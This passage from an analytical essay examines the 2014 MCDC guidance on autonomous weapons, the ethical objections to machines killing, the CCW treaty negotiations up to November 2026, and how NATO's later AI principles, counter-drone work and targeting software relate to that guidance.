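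Misuse means deliberately using a system for something outside its design, such as sending a self-navigating truck into a crowd. Because machines, unlike soldiers, cannot refuse an illegal order, Kuptel and Williams recommend built-in constraints against illegal acts and approval from higher authority for certain tasks. They also include under misuse the objection that no machine should decide to kill a person. That is an objection to building such weapons, not to misusing them, because a weapon designed to find and kill people is working as intended when it does so.

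The MCDC policy guidance warns of several unintended consequences. People receiving humanitarian aid may be afraid of the machines that deliver it. Enemies who can no longer kill many soldiers may attack civilians instead. Soldiers who rarely carry out operations themselves may lose their skills and come to value courage less. Governments may also use force more readily when fewer of their own people are at risk.

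The benefits include protection for soldiers and possibly for civilians, since a machine does not get tired, frightened or vengeful. Kuptel and Williams add that states may become more willing to stop a genocide if they can send mostly machines. They also list this readiness to use force as a danger, under unintended consequences. Whether it is good or bad depends on which wars governments choose, and they do not say how to weigh the benefit against the danger.

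Mayer argues that the benefits of armed machines could create a duty to use them. If a machine could patrol the edge of a base in a combat zone as well as soldiers could, at reasonable cost, he thinks the state would arguably owe it to its soldiers to use one. He openly assumes that the technology performs as its supporters expect. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption, so his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts it.

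### Whether a machine can kill in self-defence

A more fundamental objection applies even to a machine that never makes mistakes. People may kill intentionally only in self-defence or for some other recognised reason, such as acting for the state in war. A machine has no right to life, so it has no right to defend itself, and it cannot be an agent of the state because it is only a tool of the people who control it. It therefore has no justification for killing anyone. Kuptel and Williams reply that if an operator or commander can be linked to the decision to kill, the machine may not really be making it, though they regard this as a partial answer.

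For simple weapons such as guided missiles, the justification for using force has to come from the person who fires them, so nobody thinks the weapon itself needs a right to self-defence. The premise that force must be justified by self-defence is also doubtful in war, where soldiers may lawfully attack enemies who are not threatening them.

The answer gets weaker as people leave more to the machine. Mayer distinguishes several decisions that an autonomous weapon might make: searching for possible targets, judging which are legitimate, deciding whether an attack is permissible with civilians nearby, and choosing which rules of engagement apply. A commander makes most of these decisions in advance when sending a weapon to destroy radars in a defined area, but few when telling it to enter a town and deal with the enemy.

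The responsibility gap also weakens this reply, because it is hard to say that a person decided on an attack that nobody could have foreseen. Nor does the reply answer the view, which Kuptel and Williams report, that human dignity allows only a human to kill another human on purpose. A commander's general approval of an attack will not satisfy people who hold that view.

### Closing principles and public debate

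Kuptel and Williams end with four principles. Commanders remain responsible for their machines, and in certain cases operators and designers do too. Ministries should comply with the law, contemporary ethics and public opinion when they develop and use systems, and should consider the risk of failing to do so. Research should bring engineers together with lawyers and ethicists. Countries should cooperate and develop the technology openly.

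The 2014 MCDC policy guidance predicts that the commander's responsibility will be a "natural limit" on autonomy, presumably because officers will not want to answer for machines they cannot control. That may work inside an army, where a commander can lose a post over a disaster without having committed a crime. Criminal law is a weaker limit, because an error that nobody could foresee is the least likely to lead to a conviction.

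Kuptel and Williams urge policymakers to start a public debate themselves instead of reacting to headlines, and to be open about ethical concerns as well as benefits. But they also want campaigns to "correctly inform the public", and they tell policymakers not to be put off by negative media debates. Campaigns can correct factual mistakes, such as confusing a remotely piloted drone with an autonomous one, but whether a machine may kill is an ethical question. A ministry that treated opposition on that question as ignorance would not be holding the debate that Kuptel and Williams call for.

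### The treaty talks since 2014

Kuptel and Williams thought existing law was sufficient to govern autonomous systems, but they recommended that states agree on how to use them lawfully. The members of the CCW have been trying to do something similar ever since. They set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, and in 2023 they asked it to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

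The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the description of these weapons that the group had provisionally agreed on by December 2025. It covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Like the American directive, it focuses on the functions that lead to an attack. A draft report followed in July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would have prohibited using such weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and would have required human judgement and control.

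In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for new binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and would limit where and for how long others may operate (Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, 2022). The ICRC considered the 2026 draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban targeting people. It also wanted to limit these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that briefly carries troops may be a lawful target, but it could be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

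The ICRC finds it hard to imagine how an autonomous weapon could attack people in realistic combat without a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. This is a strong argument against relying on status alone. Combatants who surrender become protected because of what they do, and Kuptel and Williams themselves consider judging behaviour the more complicated task for a machine.

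The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair told a preparatory meeting (transcript in UN, 2026). In a message reproduced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed and called the agreement an important step towards regulation. Løvold is harsher in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), describing the report as heavily watered down and blaming the two countries.

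In November the CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva to decide what should follow. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*). A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support, but the CCW decides by consensus. Løvold reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced it, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

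NATO members were divided. The United States helped to weaken a process that a Dutch ambassador had chaired for three years and that the Dutch government had publicly welcomed as a step towards regulation. According to Løvold, one draft at the conference would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This approach is closer to what Kuptel and Williams recommended in 2014 than to what the Red Cross wants.

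The ICRC kept up its pressure after the conference. In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) insisted that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Løvold expects that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, in a forum where Russia and the United States would have no veto.

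## What NATO did with the guidance

NATO was not obliged to act on the guidance, which was a recommendation from a campaign that NATO does not run. Some later work cites the guidance or names the 2013–2014 project as its origin. NATO's own policies on artificial intelligence (AI) only resemble the guidance. This is much weaker evidence of influence, because other people in defence were reaching similar conclusions at the time. For example, in a December 2015 paper for the US Army War College, Caton argued that policy should treat autonomy as a function that varies rather than as a fixed property of a system. The Defense Science Board had recommended something similar in 2012.

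### The Thessaloniki conference and the 2015 book

Eleven weeks after the guidance appeared, legal advisers from across NATO met in Thessaloniki to discuss the law of armed conflict. In *USANATO Judge Advocate Talks Future Weapons at NATO Legal Conference*, Reff (2015) writes that the conference followed an 18-month study led by ACT on whether emerging capabilities can comply with that law. This description fits the MCDC project, but Reff does not name the study or say that it prompted the conference.

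Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Thurnher, co-author of the 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, gave a featured talk there on autonomous weapons. He said taking part in "projects like these" helps shape future NATO doctrine and policy, but Reff gives no example of doctrine that changed.

The 2015 book has a much clearer connection. General Jean-Paul Paloméros, the French officer who then commanded ACT, writes in its foreword that the work "had its genesis" in the campaign. Members of the project expanded on their studies, and several new authors joined them. ACT had reason to expect readers because, according to the preface, the previous volume in the series, on assessing operations, had been downloaded almost 4,000 times and had influenced American doctrine. But the book has no more official standing than the guidance, since a notice at the front attributes its opinions solely to the contributors.

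Its thirteen chapters cover engineering in much more detail than the guidance does. Tom Keeley, who runs a company that develops decision-making technology, proposes a way to trace the decisions software makes, which would help states follow the guidance's advice on auditing. Three Canadian defence scientists advise planners to consider many combinations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft early on, instead of replacing one aircraft with another. This is a practical answer to Kuptel and Williams's complaint that cost comparisons start from a task designed around a crew.

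Andreas Tolk's chapter in Williams and Scharre's book shows how a coalition's machines can fail as a group even when each works properly. In his simulation, drones patrol six zones, which could belong to different coalition partners. The drones try to cover their own zone evenly, avoid colliding with one another, and keep a safe distance from drones in the neighbouring zone. They rarely visit some patches near the borders, although no rule keeps them out, and an enemy could shelter there.

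Tolk calls the example trivial and easy to fix, but it shows a weakness in the guidance, which recommends that allies tell one another what their machines do and might do next. The allies in the example could all do that and still miss the gap, because each rule is sensible by itself. They would have to simulate or fly the drones together to find it.

### The research agenda

Kuptel and Williams had named five research priorities and recommended follow-on studies in the campaign's next cycle. Major-General Husniaux, NATO's chief scientist, set out a similar agenda in the book's afterword.

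| Priority in the guidance (2014) | Treatment in the afterword (2015) |
|---|---|
| New ways to use autonomous systems, and new tasks for them | Kept, with more on testing and trust |
| Countering autonomous systems | Kept, almost word for word |
| Cyber attack and defence systems | Reduced to the risk that hackers hijack a machine |
| Effects on the character of war, including swarms and human–machine teams | Kept, with more on military professions; human–machine teams become a separate topic |
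| Command and control | Kept, almost word for word |

The shared wording is the best evidence that the guidance reached senior people in NATO. Both texts warn that defenders may be unable to rely on "traditional jamming" against autonomous machines, predict that autonomy will blur the boundaries between levels of command, and call autonomy the end result of a "constellation" of supporting technologies. Husniaux credits the last idea to a 2014 symposium of NATO's Science and Technology Board and does not mention the guidance.

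The repetition is not an independent endorsement, however, because Williams worked on both publications and he or a colleague may have supplied the text. Husniaux also notes that the board had already made autonomy one of its priority areas. The book may have helped add detail to an agenda that NATO's scientists had started without it.

The change to the cyber priority altered its meaning. Kuptel and Williams had meant autonomous cyber systems, such as a program that finds an intruder in a network and shuts down part of the network without human approval. Husniaux was concerned with someone taking over a robot. He observed that a machine that communicates less is harder to hijack, but also harder to recover afterwards.

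### Work that drew on the guidance

ACT took up the second priority almost immediately. In the campaign's 2015–2016 cycle, it led a project on countering unmanned autonomous systems on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. The project built on the 2013–2014 work and defined autonomy by how a machine interacts with people, regardless of its technology. In January 2016, participants played a table-top war game in Norfolk, using cards that described possible future systems, to explore how these might change operations and which countermeasures would matter. A later game tested the project's concept, and NMIOTC, a NATO maritime training centre, published a notice about it titled *Counter Unmanned Autonomous Systems Concept Development Assessment Game Limited Objective Experiment*.

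The project then graded autonomy from 0 (fully controlled) to 6 (totally independent), on the kind of scale that Williams had criticised. *The Unmanned Autonomous Systems Cyberspace Arena (UCA)* (Biagini, Forconi and colleagues, 2016) describes a matrix that relates the level of autonomy to the type of operation and the type of unit. The matrix follows the guidance's advice that the right amount of control depends on the situation. But ACT had adopted the guidance's emphasis on people and not its emphasis on functions.

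Biagini and his co-authors, several of them from a NATO simulation centre in Rome, focused mainly on cyber security. They designed a simulated network for autonomous machines, connected to real equipment, in which a hostile computer attacks both the real and the simulated parts. Users could then see how well communications hold up and how quickly countermeasures work. The design grew out of an Italian military research programme. They list the guidance in their references but never discuss it. They address Husniaux's narrower version of the cyber priority.

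Outside NATO, a British policy review adopted the project's term "systems with autonomous capabilities". In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, published by King's College London, Krause (2021) argues that autonomy is a matter of degree and that this term is better than "autonomous systems". Kuptel and Williams had used it throughout the guidance, but Krause takes it from the 2015 book, which the review dates to 2016, and does not list the guidance among its references. The review also borrows Scharre's three dimensions of autonomy.

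A group of experts had suggested the phrase, but seven years later Krause called it "NATO terminology". Krause also attributed to NATO the view that truly autonomous systems do not yet exist, although the book disclaims any authority to speak for NATO. The phrase did little to settle the definition, since the same review also quotes the British defence ministry's much narrower one.

### Later research on the same priorities

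The campaign returned to the subject with a project on military uses of AI, automation and robotics, which NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) co-led. According to ACT's *Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Robotics (MUAAR)* (2019), the project aimed to compile a list of military tasks that could benefit from these technologies and estimate which would benefit most. This is close to the guidance's first priority, finding new uses and tasks. The project also covered space and cyberspace, which the guidance had left out.

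The fact sheet does not mention the guidance, and its tone is very different. It presents the technology as a possible "fourth offset", a revolutionary way to compensate for a military disadvantage. It also lists cost savings among the expected benefits, which Kuptel and Williams had declined to do. It does not mention law, ethics or human control, unless they are among the "barriers" to adoption that the project would look for ways to overcome. An updated version, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Robotics (MUAAR)* (2020), links the work to preserving NATO's military edge over a potential adversary. The same command was involved in both projects, but the fact sheets contain no sign that it used the guidance as a checklist.

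NATO has done far more on countering drones. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2020) describes a programme of experiments, begun with a workshop in Rome in July 2019, to support a handbook on the subject. Savage (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes in September that NATO would publish its first counter-drone doctrine that year.

By 2026 the effort had become one of ACT's flagship projects, the Layered Counter-UAS Initiative. It aims to connect sensors, command systems and weapons across national and NATO forces, according to JATEC's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) is Building NATO’s Approach to a Fast-Moving Threat* (2026). In June, Finland hosted the initiative's second main experiment, which worked on linking separate counter-drone units.

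NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) presents this programme as an application of lessons from the war in Ukraine. The war would have forced NATO to act even without the guidance, so the guidance should not be credited with the programme. The problem is also broader than the one Kuptel and Williams raised. They were concerned about machines that keep working when a defender jams their communications, but counter-drone units must also stop ordinary drones that a pilot controls by radio.

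The war also provided evidence about the fourth priority, the changing character of war. At ACT's annual conference on new concepts in 2023, an engineer from the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, reported that small off-the-shelf drones had become standard in Ukraine because they were adaptable, quick to deploy and hard to detect. Ukraine had also used uncrewed boats to damage Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Kuptel and Williams had asked for strategic research on such changes, but NATO learned much of what it did about them by watching other countries fight.

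Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, summarise research by NATO's Science and Technology Organization from 2010 to 2021. On command and control, they report that centralised management of uncrewed vehicles will not cope with changing conditions where information is scarce, and that AI could help the vehicles plan for themselves. This fits the guidance's trade-off between central and distributed decisions. Some of the research began before the guidance existed, so the similarity may not be due to the guidance.

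### NATO's policies on AI and autonomy

NATO's defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021. Its six principles of responsible use overlap heavily with the guidance.

| NATO principle | Nearest advice in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Existing law applies, and states must review new weapons |
| Responsibility and accountability | Commanders remain responsible, as do operators and designers in certain cases |
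| Explainability and traceability | Build in auditing and data retention; commanders must understand how a system will respond |
| Reliability | Develop methods for testing and certification |
| Governability, including the ability to switch a system off | Always provide a way to adjust human control |
| Bias mitigation | None |

The US Department of Defense is a more likely source for NATO's list. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's list repeats most of those words and adds lawfulness. Its inclusion of bias also suggests a later origin, because Kuptel and Williams wrote before policymakers commonly worried about unfair results from machine learning. The MCDC guidance and NATO's list also cover somewhat different machines, since an autopilot may perform an autonomous function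 without AI, and AI may only advise a person.

NATO dealt with autonomy separately, in an implementation plan of October 2022. When it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it kept the six principles and paid more attention to testing and generative AI.

NATO's official definition of "autonomous" departs from the guidance more clearly. It describes a system that decides and acts to reach its goals within set limits, using acquired knowledge and a changing awareness of its situation, and whose course of action may be unpredictable. The reference to unpredictability resembles Williams's distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. But the definition applies the term to a whole system, which Kuptel and Williams had advised against, and does not cover how much control people keep.

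The MCDC guidance also urged standards bodies to advise on terminology. Eight years later, Granak and colleagues warned that the research they reviewed did not rely on approved common language and might use AI terms inconsistently. The guidance had little visible effect on terminology, even among NATO's scientists.

The same science organisation also held a workshop on "meaningful human control", the idea that people should have real influence over what a machine does, not just a formal power to approve it. The workshop's report, published in 2023, includes scenarios that show the kinds of situation its experts had in mind. This is a clear improvement on the guidance, which gives no such scenarios for its conclusions about control.

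### When the machine only advises

In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, for the command that runs its military operations. The software combines data from many sources and helps staff analyse it, plan operations and find targets. People still decide whether to attack, so the system is not an autonomous weapon under the American directive.

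The guidance's broader approach works better here, because it treats analysis as a function that a person can hand over like any other. Kuptel and Williams expected autonomous functions to process complex situations and help people make better-informed decisions. They quoted the slogan "He who decides fastest, wins!" and were enthusiastic about the speed these functions would bring, especially against targets that soon move or disappear.

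They noticed the danger too, but only in half a sentence of the legal chapter, which lists the ability of systems "to influence judgements about proportionality and distinction" among the most serious concerns about targeting. Suppose software marks forty vehicles as military and an officer has ten minutes to approve attacks on them. That leaves fifteen seconds for each vehicle, hardly enough to question the analysis. The officer still makes every decision, as the law expects, but relies mostly on the software's analysis. The guidance's five factors would at least prompt a ministry to ask which judgement the software had taken over and what would happen if it were wrong.

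NATO Allied Command Transformation's *International Concept Development and Experimentation Conference 2023 Synopsis* (2023) describes an earlier discussion of the same kind of delegation. A conference panel concluded that handing some decisions to AI would require support from leaders and "an uncomfortable assumption of risk". The panel proposed measuring success by the advantage gained over adversaries, using models and war games to compare AI with traditional decision-making. That would be a poor test by itself, because a faster staff could do well in a war game while approving more bad targets. The organisers would also need to count mistakes.

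Granak and colleagues found that NATO's existing processes had no automatic way to assess the credibility of information, correct for cognitive biases, or detect circular reporting, in which one report arrives through several channels and looks like independent confirmation. Software could help with all three. It could also make circular reporting worse if it treated copies of one mistaken sighting as separate evidence, and an officer who saw only the final recommendation could not easily tell that this had happened.
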